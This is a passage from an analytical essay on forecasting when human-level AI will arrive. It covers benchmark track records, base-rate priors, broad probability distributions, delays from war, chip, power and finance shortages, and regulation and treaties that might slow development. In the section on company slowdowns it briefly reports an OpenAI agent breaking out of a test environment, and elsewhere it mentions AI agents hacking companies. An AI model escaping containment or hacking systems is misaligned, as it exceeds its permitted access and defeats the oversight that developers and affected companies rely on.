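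The five results in the table are also less independent than they look, and are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones. If AI progress as a whole was faster than expected in one 18-month period, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue would all be too low.

### What a benchmark record says about the date of AGI

A forecaster who underestimated AI's progress on every benchmark should probably expect AGI sooner than before, but by less than the size of the misses suggests. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster thought AI would score 90% on a test like FrontierMath in 2040, and that any AI able to do so would be close to human level at everything. AI reached that score in 2026, which is evidence of faster progress and a reason to expect AGI earlier. But AI with that score still can't do Epoch's research or run a café reliably, so the test was a worse sign of human-level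 ability than the forecaster thought, which is a reason to expect AGI later.

The researchers who expected the mathematical breakthrough around 2054 misjudged both the speed of progress and the order of events. Only the error about speed is a reason to forecast AGI sooner, because correcting the order changes just the date for mathematics.

A benchmark also has a known maximum, so forecasters who ask when a score will reach 90% all mean the same thing. But people who agree about every trend can still disagree about how far along those trends AGI lies, so their dates for it can differ by a decade.

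Forecasts about the broader economy did better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may even turn out too high. Someone sceptical about both test scores and economic effects would have been badly wrong about the test scores but right about the economy, and human-level AI, in the sense of AI that does people's jobs, depends on both.

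### An estimate from the record of failure alone

In *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked when someone should expect AGI if they knew only that people had been trying to build it for decades without success, and roughly how often research projects that ambitious succeed. The answer is a starting point that people can adjust for everything else they know.

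The method treats each year of research as a trial. Suppose the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300. Each failure is a little evidence that the problem is hard, so the chance for the following year falls. After n failed years it is

1 / (300 + n)

If the trials began in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, 70 years have passed without success. The chance of success next year is then 1 in 370, and the chance of failure is 369/370. If next year fails too, the chance of failure in the year after is 370/371, and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, and the chance of success at some point in the next m years comes to

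1 − 369 / (369 + m)

That gives a chance of about 2% for the nine years to the end of 2035. The first-year chance of 1 in 300 is a judgement, and the table shows the results for other values.

| Chance of success in the first year | By 2035 | By 2100 | Within 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 30% | 64% |
| 1 in 300 | 2% | 17% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 6% | 22% |

In the middle row, even Chalmers's timing premise is slightly more likely to be false than true. Anyone confident that human-level AI will come within centuries therefore needs a reason beyond people's continued efforts, such as the possibility of emulating a brain.

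The estimate leaves out nearly everything that people argue about. A year in which AI research stagnated counts as one more failure and pushes the date back, and so does 2026, when AI solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. The work of a few dozen researchers in 1960 also counts as much as the work of the whole industry today.

Counting research effort instead of years corrects the second problem. Suppose people put as much effort into AI in the nine years to the end of 2035 as they did in the previous 70. This requires cumulative effort to grow by only about 8% a year. Those nine years then count as 70 trials instead of nine, and the chance of success rises from 2% to 16%.

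When trials are measured by computing power, counting each doubling as one trial is more sensible than counting every calculation, since running the same program a million times isn't a million separate attempts to invent AGI. If the past 70 years held about 70 doublings and computing power now triples every year, the next nine years hold about 14 trials, and the chance of success is roughly 4%. Counting every calculation equally puts the chance at about 99% by 2035 if the total doubles each year, because 2027 alone would contain as many trials as all of history before it. That figure can't be right, because it treats repeated runs of the same program as new attempts.

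Davidson's published estimates, which allow for growth in effort and computing power, were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Hadshar records that a team in the 2022 tournament cited them. These estimates are much lower than most current forecasts, as expected from a method that doesn't take into account what AI can do.

The method is most useful for working out how strong the other evidence has to be. A starting probability of 2% puts the odds against human-level AI by 2035 at 41 to 1. To get from there to an even chance, someone has to think the evidence now available, from METR's trend to AI's work inside the laboratories, is 41 times as likely in a world where human-level AI comes by 2035 as in one where it doesn't. Starting from Davidson's 8%, they have to think it is about 12 times as likely.

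A factor of 12 doesn't seem excessive. Few people in 1990 or 2010 would have expected systems like today's to appear more than nine years before human-level AI. A factor of 41 is harder to defend, because Erdil and others describe plausible scenarios in which AI masters mathematics and programming in 2026 but can't do everyone's job until 2040.

### Broad forecasts

Since none of these methods identifies a date, Toby Ord argues in his Forethought essay that people should spread their probability widely instead of choosing between early and late dates. His own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

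His first reason is that well-informed people disagree. To hold a narrow range, a forecaster has to think it very unlikely that any of the others sees the matter more clearly, though an equal would do so half the time. Many of them also come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no one person can judge well.

His second reason is that the forecasters themselves are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo is famous for early dates. But early in 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely single year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, and he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord splits the same distribution into American presidential terms:

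| When such AI arrives | Kokotajlo's probability, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| During the current term | 28% |
| During the next term | 35% |
| During the one after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Probability distributions over arrival dates for human-level AI usually have a long tail on the late side. Human-level AI can't arrive before today, but an obstacle nobody has thought of could delay it by decades. Ord cites a collection of leading estimates from 2023, each with an 80% range at least 50 years wide.

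Giving a single year hides how wide a forecast is. Ord complains that academics who name a year may mean a median, but most listeners take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He expected *AI 2027* to be misread this way. He also thinks that some apparent disagreements come from people describing different parts of the same distribution. If one person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years and another answers that 10 to 20 years is more likely, both can be right. Ord's own median is 2038, but he treats an earlier date as a serious possibility. He puts about a 20% chance on the next five years, and a straight line from there to his median gives roughly 40% by the end of 2035.

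His argument from disagreement is weaker if some forecasters deserve more trust than others. Suppose one forecaster gives human-level AI a 70% chance by 2035 and another gives it 20%. Weighting them equally gives 45%. If the first has been more accurate lately and deserves twice the weight, the average is about 53%. Todd's scoring is a reason to adjust the weights somewhat, but not to ignore the second forecaster, because it covers only one short period of unusually fast progress.

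Forecasters have also changed their estimates since Ord wrote. Kokotajlo's group now gives expert-level AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, well above the 27% he had given it by 2028. Such a large change within a year is a reason for caution about narrow ranges, particularly since Kokotajlo had moved his dates later during 2025.

### Whether to plan mainly for early dates

People can accept a wide range of dates and still think that most preparation should be for the early ones. If powerful AI comes in 2028, few people will have prepared for it, so each person's work will matter more than if it comes in 2045, when many more people will have had much more time to prepare.

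How much more good early work has to do to be the better choice depends on the forecast. Ord gives a 20% chance that AI will come in the next five years. At those odds, an hour spent preparing for that period has to do at least four times as much good if AI comes then as an hour spent preparing for later would do if it doesn't. In early 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance for the next five years at slightly more than half, which makes early work the better choice even if an hour does the same amount of good in both cases.

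Ord replies that slow projects can be worth much more than quick ones. Founding an organisation, training students or starting a research field takes years to bring benefits, which then compound. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. On his forecast, a project that needs five years has a 20% chance of coming too late, so it is still better than a quick one if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good. On Kokotajlo's forecast, it would have to do more than twice as much.

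A plan for AI arriving in 2035 also has to allow for political and industrial change. Ord points out that 2035 falls in the presidential term after next, that the leading AI companies may be different by then, and that China may have built its own chip industry. Work that depends on today's companies and politicians is less valuable the later AI arrives, even if the work is finished first.

He still wants governments, universities and civil society to do more about early arrival than its probability alone would suggest, because they would be least prepared for it. But he thinks specialists in AI risk already do this, and that some may be betting on an early date instead of just hedging against one.

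## Disasters and shortages that could delay human-level AI

The timing premise is that human-level AI will come before long, "absent defeaters", and the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci thought that qualification made the argument trivial. He heard Chalmers present the argument at the City University of New York before the paper came out. By his account, someone asked what a defeater was, and Chalmers answered, roughly, that it was any obstacle to AI development, whether from people or nature. Pigliucci complained that Chalmers was then claiming only that superintelligence will come unless something stops it.

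In Chalmers's published paper, however, a defeater can only stop people from using an ability they already have. Nobody has the ability to build a perpetual motion machine, so the claim that one will exist if there are no defeaters is false, however much time and money inventors get. The timing premise could be false in the same way, so it isn't trivial.

The premise could be true even if a war in 2030 ended AI research for ever, so Pigliucci's complaint still matters to anyone who wants to know what will happen. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested in a commentary on the paper that people might destroy themselves through disease, environmental damage or weapons before any intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied, "Perhaps so, perhaps not," and said he was happy enough with his limited conclusion, but a forecast for 2035 has to take such events into account.

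Shortages are an awkward case, as Chalmers admitted. If a company knows how to build human-level AI but has to wait two years for chips, it has the ability, and the shortage is just bad luck. If the only workable design needs more electricity than humanity could generate in three centuries, it seems more natural to say that people never had the ability, which would make the premise false. One sensible test is whether people could end the shortage within the time allowed. They could build many chip factories and power stations in three centuries, but not necessarily by 2035.

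Chalmers also noted that most feedback loops in nature slow or stop when a resource such as energy runs short, but he thought foreseeable energy supplies would probably be enough for many generations of machines more intelligent than people.

### Short delays and lasting catastrophes

A three-year delay can easily make a forecast for 2035 wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2035, or 45% in total. A three-year delay would push any arrival expected in 2033, 2034 or 2035 past the deadline and reduce the total to 30%. The same delay hardly affects a forecast for 2300, because few people put much probability on the three years just before it.

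With a catastrophe that ends research for good, a longer forecast is the more exposed one, because there is more time for the catastrophe to happen. If the risk is r each year, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in n years is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If a catastrophe that could prevent human-level AI has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens is 4% over nine years and 63% over 200. The 63% applies only if human-level AI would otherwise take the full 200 years, since a catastrophe can't prevent AI that already exists. If human-level AI would otherwise arrive in 2045, about 19 years from now, the chance that a catastrophe happens first is 9%.

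The figure of 0.5% is an illustration, and experts' estimates imply a lower figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. In a scenario where AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100, and attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. These figures imply a total risk of about 7% by 2100, or 0.1% a year. At that rate, the chance is about 1% over nine years and 18% over 200.

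Even a catastrophe on that scale might not end AI research. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and about a hundred years later Europeans were printing books with movable type.

### Nuclear war and pandemics

A nuclear war could destroy chip factories, data centres and power grids, and the survivors would have more urgent uses for whatever was left. A limited war that spared the main chip-making countries might delay AI by a few years, while a full-scale war between major powers could easily delay it by decades. Rebuilding would probably take much less time than the original work did, because copies of the research would survive in many places.

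The panel's estimates imply about a 5% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that AI doesn't cause, such as a nuclear war or pandemic. Spread evenly, that is well under 1% for the nine years to the end of 2035. This figure understates the risk of a delay, because a war could stop chip production for years without killing a tenth of the world's population.

Pandemics do less damage to machines. OpenAI released both GPT-3 and ChatGPT during the Covid-19 pandemic, and much AI research can continue from home. Another pandemic like Covid-19 might delay AI companies by several months, mainly by disrupting supplies. A much deadlier one, perhaps from an engineered virus, could delay them by years if too few people were well enough to run power stations and chip factories.

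### A conflict over Taiwan

Even a conventional war could interrupt AI progress. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, factories in Taiwan make 92% of leading-edge logic chips, the kind that do AI's calculations. The Taiwanese company TSMC also does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins those chips to their memory. A Chinese invasion or blockade could therefore cut off most new AI chips at once.

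If no new AI chips arrived for three years, the chips already in data centres would keep working, but AI companies' computing power would stop growing. The computing power of new AI chips currently grows about 2.5-fold a year, so companies would end up with about a sixteenth of the computing power they would otherwise have had. If production then resumed at its old level and grew as before, computing power would stay about three years behind.

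AI itself might be delayed by less than that, because researchers could keep improving algorithms with the chips they had. But a new leading-edge factory takes years to build, so destroying Taiwan's factories could cause a longer delay than blockading them.

Toby Ord's essay for Forethought includes an invasion of Taiwan among the things that might happen by 2035. Ord also thinks American export controls may backfire by giving China both a reason and thirteen years to develop its own chip industry. If China succeeded, a war that cut off the West's chips might affect which country builds human-level AI first more than when it is built.

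### A disaster caused by AI

Smaller disasters are much more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that if it happened by 2050, it had an even chance of happening by 2035, which implies a 31% to 35% chance by then. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

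A disaster might not damage the AI industry much. Any delay would probably come from how governments and the public reacted, unless the disaster hit the power grid or data centres.

An AI-caused catastrophe big enough to halt research directly is much less likely while AI remains below human level. In the panel's slow scenario, the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. In the rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, these figures rise to 1% and 5%, with 10% by 2100. Most of the added risk would therefore come after human-level AI had arrived, too late to delay it.

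### Running out of other industries' chips

Progress could also slow without a disaster if AI companies can't get computing power as fast as they do now. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy NVIDIA's H100. There are signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of NVIDIA's next generation of chips show up in its accounts.

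A more predictable slowdown may come around 2030. Part of the recent growth in AI chip production came from using factory capacity that would otherwise have served phones and computers, which can't continue once AI uses all of that capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic chips, but over 90% of the advanced packaging and of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

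Chip packaging is an example of how a shortage can ease. Customers had taken nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity, so the company built more. By outside estimates, its monthly capacity rose almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

The supply of logic chips is harder to expand because the machines that print them are so complex. 80,000 Hours says the number of these machines in operation grows by only about 20% a year. If total output grew at that rate while AI's use of advanced chips doubled every year, AI's share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 100% by about 2030. Its share is already rising fast, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* forecasts that AI will account for most of the demand for TSMC's 3-nanometre chips in 2026.

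Growth would continue after that, because manufacturers would keep expanding and each generation of chips would do more than the last. Reuters' *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that TSMC plans to increase capacity for its newest chips by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. That is much faster than 20%, though capacity for a new type of chip always grows fast at first because it starts from a small base.

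Suppose that from 2030 output grows 20% a year and chips get 40% better each year. Computing power would then grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. How much this matters depends on how much more computing power human-level AI needs than companies have at the end of 2026:

| Increase needed | Date if 2.5-fold growth continues | Date if growth slows to 1.7-fold in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Mid-2029 | Mid-2029 |
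| 100-fold | Start of 2032 | Mid-2033 |
| 1,000-fold | Mid-2034 | Late 2037 |
| 10,000-fold | Early 2037 | Early 2042 |

Nobody knows which row is right. If human-level AI needs a 1,000-fold increase, the slowdown delays it from just before 2035 to well after. If it needs only a tenfold increase, it arrives before the slowdown begins. The delay is no longer than about five years in any of these cases.

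The leading companies may also escape the slowdown for a while by using a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown around fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. A company that started with 10% of the world's supply could grow fourfold a year for almost five years before it had all of it, if the total grew 2.5-fold a year.

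Companies are also getting more out of each chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. These savings don't directly make better models cheaper to train, but a company that needs fewer chips to serve its customers can use the rest for research.

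### Electricity and grid connections

New chips are useless until a data centre has the power to run them. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres' electricity use would grow to about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI as the most important driver. Connecting a data centre to the grid can also take years if the local grid needs new power lines or substations.

However, a company doesn't need most of the world's data centres to train the first human-level AI. The projected 945 terawatt-hours averages about 108 gigawatts, while Epoch AI puts the capacity of Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 gigawatts. A general shortage of connections is therefore less likely to stop companies from training a human-level AI than to limit how many copies they can run.

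Power could still become a serious obstacle if training keeps growing. If the largest site had to double in size every year from 1.1 gigawatts, it would need about 35 gigawatts after five years, almost a third of the projected average for all data centres. Companies could split a training run among several sites, move to places with spare power, or generate their own. These options take time and money, but a power shortage is much more likely to delay progress by a few years than to stop it permanently.

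### Borrowed money

Financing could disappear much faster than chips or electricity, because lenders can decide within a week to stop lending. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would then have to use savings or borrow to keep expanding at this rate.

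Borrowing makes the expansion depend on lenders' confidence that AI will earn enough to repay them. If profits fall short, investors could withdraw, and companies would have to cancel orders for chips and data centres. In his Forethought essay, Ord suggests that a bubble could burst by 2035 and put overextended companies out of business.

A crash would slow the growth of computing power without destroying what already exists. If chip sales stayed flat for two years, companies' total computing power would still rise about 2.2-fold, instead of more than sixfold. That would leave them about 14 months behind where they would otherwise have been, and the gap would gradually widen towards two years even after sales started growing again. A deeper crash would cause a longer delay, but new owners would take over bankrupt companies' data centres and keep using the chips.

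The best evidence against an early crash is that customers are paying a lot for AI. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, when its annualized revenue was $47 billion. By the third quarter, the company was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI. Its revenue therefore probably covered this spending, though it also has other costs.

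80,000 Hours estimated in July that the AI industry as a whole would invest perhaps $600 billion in 2026 and need about as much annual revenue to earn a good return. OpenAI and Anthropic were then on track for combined annualized revenue of just over $200 billion by the end of the year. Even if revenue only doubled each year after that, it would reach $600 billion in about 19 months. But the industry keeps investing more, so the revenue it needs keeps rising.

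### Ten steps to 2043

All of these risks can delay AI in the same decade, so a forecaster has to combine them somehow. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, did this by multiplication. Ari Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI and robots would be able to do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour. They listed ten things that would all have to go right and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had:

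| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
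| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The low result comes mainly from the first five steps, which reduce the chance to 1.1%, rather than from disasters. The other five steps multiply that by 0.38.

If regulation is left out, the other four risks give a 46% chance of a derailment by 2043. Spreading that risk evenly over the 20 years from 2023 gives about 24% for the nine years to the end of 2035. A forecaster who gave human-level AI an even chance by then if nothing went wrong would have to lower that estimate to about 38%. The conversion is rough because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered events that would prevent success by 2043, and a shorter delay could be enough to miss 2035.

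Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also set a target that is much harder to reach than human-level AI. A system could match a person at intellectual work without robots, a low price or mass production. Leaving out those three steps raises their estimate from 0.4% to about 9%. Their cost step also looks too pessimistic. They thought efficiency would have to improve at least 100,000-fold, which would take a little over five years if costs keep falling ninefold a year, the slowest rate in Epoch AI's range. But Epoch AI's figures are for things AI can already do, and the cost of new abilities might fall more slowly.

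Paul Christiano objected to the multiplication. He gave the example of adding five uncertain quantities, each with an even chance of being above its average. All five will be above average only once in 32 tries, but their total will be above average half the time, because a high value in one can make up for a low value in another. In the same way, unexpectedly good algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips. Christiano later conceded that the cost step allowed for algorithms much better than the brain's, but he still thought the estimate required too many separate successes.

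Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had already made each probability conditional on success in the earlier steps. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, but estimating them well is difficult. If ten steps each have an 80% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is 11% if they are independent, but could be as high as 80% if they all depend on a single underlying cause. A forecaster who slightly underestimates the connection between steps at each of the ten can end up with a result that is far too low.

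A critic pointed out, for example, that the figure for war relied heavily on a conflict over Taiwan, but that Taiwan would matter much less if chip production had already grown massively, as the fifth step assumes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that their figure might be too high because they had been thinking of where companies make chips today.

The critic also noticed that all the surprises on the list were bad. An international race to build AI could speed up progress, as could an investment boom or an early AI that was expensive to run but very good at science. If each of these had a 5% chance of putting the world on course for success by 2043, the chance of at least one would be 14%, about 35 times the original estimate for all ten steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that including such events was reasonable and would give a much higher estimate.

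## Decisions that could delay human-level AI

Chalmers thought that if people were able to build AI but didn't, the most likely reason would be that they decided not to, or that others decided to stop them. He gave little argument for ranking these motivational defeaters first and didn't explain why they were more likely than disasters. One plausible reason is that people's motive to stop grows as AI gets more powerful, whereas the risk of a disaster such as a pandemic has little to do with how powerful AI is.

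Disinclination, in which most people lose the desire to build human-level AI as it gets closer, is a weak obstacle on its own because nearly everyone who could build it would have to lose interest. If four out of five capable companies lose interest, the fifth can still go ahead. Active prevention, perhaps by legal, financial or military means, can work even when many people want to build human-level AI, as long as someone powerful enough is determined to stop them. Chalmers thought it entirely possible that someone would try, but he wasn't sure they could succeed indefinitely.

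His ranking covered the whole path to superintelligence. People might build human-level AI willingly and only then decide to go no further.

Chalmers and a group of cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, discussed whether the military or another branch of government might try to stop AI because of the risk of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it would not, because holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. Chalmers added that one might even expect an arms race. This argument is strong against one country stopping alone, but much weaker against an agreement that also stops its rival, provided each side can check what the other is doing.

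### How willing people are to slow down

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 US adults surveyed in September said AI was developing too quickly, while 8% said too slowly. The share who said "too quickly" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

In a poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half felt the same about competing with China. The public seems less worried about the race than the people at West Point were. But the pollsters didn't ask whether people would accept a halt or what they would give up for one. It is also unclear whom they would vote for to get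 one, since 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely, and strong public support for building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning. The ban as worded would still allow human-level AI, but it might stop companies earlier, because they can't be sure before a training run how capable the model will be.

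Many of the people who build AI want a way to slow it down. By early August 2026, 1,324 employees of AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July (Willison, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of them. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

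By September some of their bosses had gone further. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI, though he added that progress would still seem fast. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Pachocki said he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

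Critics doubt the companies' motives. When Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option of a temporary pause, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called this convenient for a company that would keep earning revenue during the pause. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public, and asked why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. These are good reasons not to leave the rules to Anthropic. A forecast, though, depends more on whether the companies would stop than on why, and a company in the lead may have a selfish reason to want everyone to stop.

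AI companies have a mixed record on slowing development. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after one of its agents broke out of a test environment, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). But companies can also withdraw voluntary commitments. Frontier Voices' *Competition* records that in February Anthropic had dropped the core pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set conditions for training more capable models.

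### Treaties that would stop AI before human level

In March 2023 an open letter called on every AI company to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. Advocates of a halt have since focused more on proposals that would bind governments.

One of the most detailed proposals is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twenty times that many to train GPT-4. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer, such as work on more efficient training methods. People could keep using existing models.

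If countries signed and obeyed such a treaty now, it would stop AI from reaching human level, unless today's systems already have. Its drafters admitted that the political will for it didn't yet exist. Negotiating it would also take time. The main negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years, and the treaty came into force two years later. If the AI Futures Project is right that human-level AI will arrive in 2027 or 2028, a treaty that took five years would come too late to delay it.

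### Limits that apply above human level

The companies' own proposals are mostly about what happens after human-level AI. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each one. Since the limits are on how far AI may exceed people, the proposal would allow human-level AI.

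OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin found that the proposal doesn't specify where that threshold would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

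Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It is measured before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so it misses much of what makes models capable. It is also easy to game, and limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

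Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, illustrate the first problem. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they predicted text about equally well, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of overall capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3.

Anthropic has proposed a different kind of limit, a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve the next one. This is one of five principles for federal law that its chief executive set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The other four cover risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and pacing development more generally.

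According to Parekh (2026), Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If every generation took that long and all work stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by less than a fifth, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would roughly double it. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models could keep working. Investors don't seem to have expected a large cost, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. But a legal wait of 90 days could slow the feedback loop that the earliest forecasts rely on, and unlike OpenAI's limits, it would apply before AI reaches human level.

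### Laws in force and the US government's position

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave regulation a 30% chance of derailing progress by 2043, but no law now in force comes close to doing so. California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These laws add paperwork and some risk of fines, and an audit might embarrass a careless company into delaying a model, but none of them limits a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it.

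The sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI want more protection. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) calls recent cases of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot to us all".

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and it gives the model's maker extra duties but does not ban the model. The Commission could delay a product's launch in Europe and so reduce the revenue that pays for the next model, but an American company could still train human-level AI in the United States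 and use it internally.

Rules that use a training threshold can also miss improvements made after training. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most governments were assuming better AI would come from larger training runs, just as companies were turning to models that improve their answers by doing more computation when someone uses them.

The US government opposes a slowdown for much the same reason as the people at West Point. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Donald Trump has pushed back against slowing AI because China might gain an advantage. In November Trump accepted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

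Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Parekh notes, but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. A federal law that seriously slowed AI is therefore unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes position, perhaps after a disaster. The next president will take office almost seven years before the end of 2035, and could still delay human-level AI past that date if it hadn't already arrived.

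### How long a limit on computing power could hold

Treaty drafters like to limit computing power because inspectors can count chips more easily than ideas. The weakness of such a limit is that better algorithms let companies do more with the same chips. If human-level AI needs R times today's effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithms, the wait in years is

log R / log (c × e)

where c is the factor by which computing power grows each year and e is the factor by which efficiency improves. A complete freeze on computing power sets c to 1.

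Suppose that human-level AI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and that efficiency improves threefold a year. If computing power is frozen, reaching that level takes about 6.3 years. If computing power also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and it takes about 2.8 years. Starting from December 2026, the freeze would delay human-level AI by roughly 3.5 years, from the autumn of 2029 to the spring of 2033, which is still before 2035.

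Fourfold annual growth matches Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's computing power, but the computing power of new chips sold worldwide grows only about 2.5-fold a year. At that slower rate, the wait without a freeze is 3.4 years, so the freeze adds 2.9 years.

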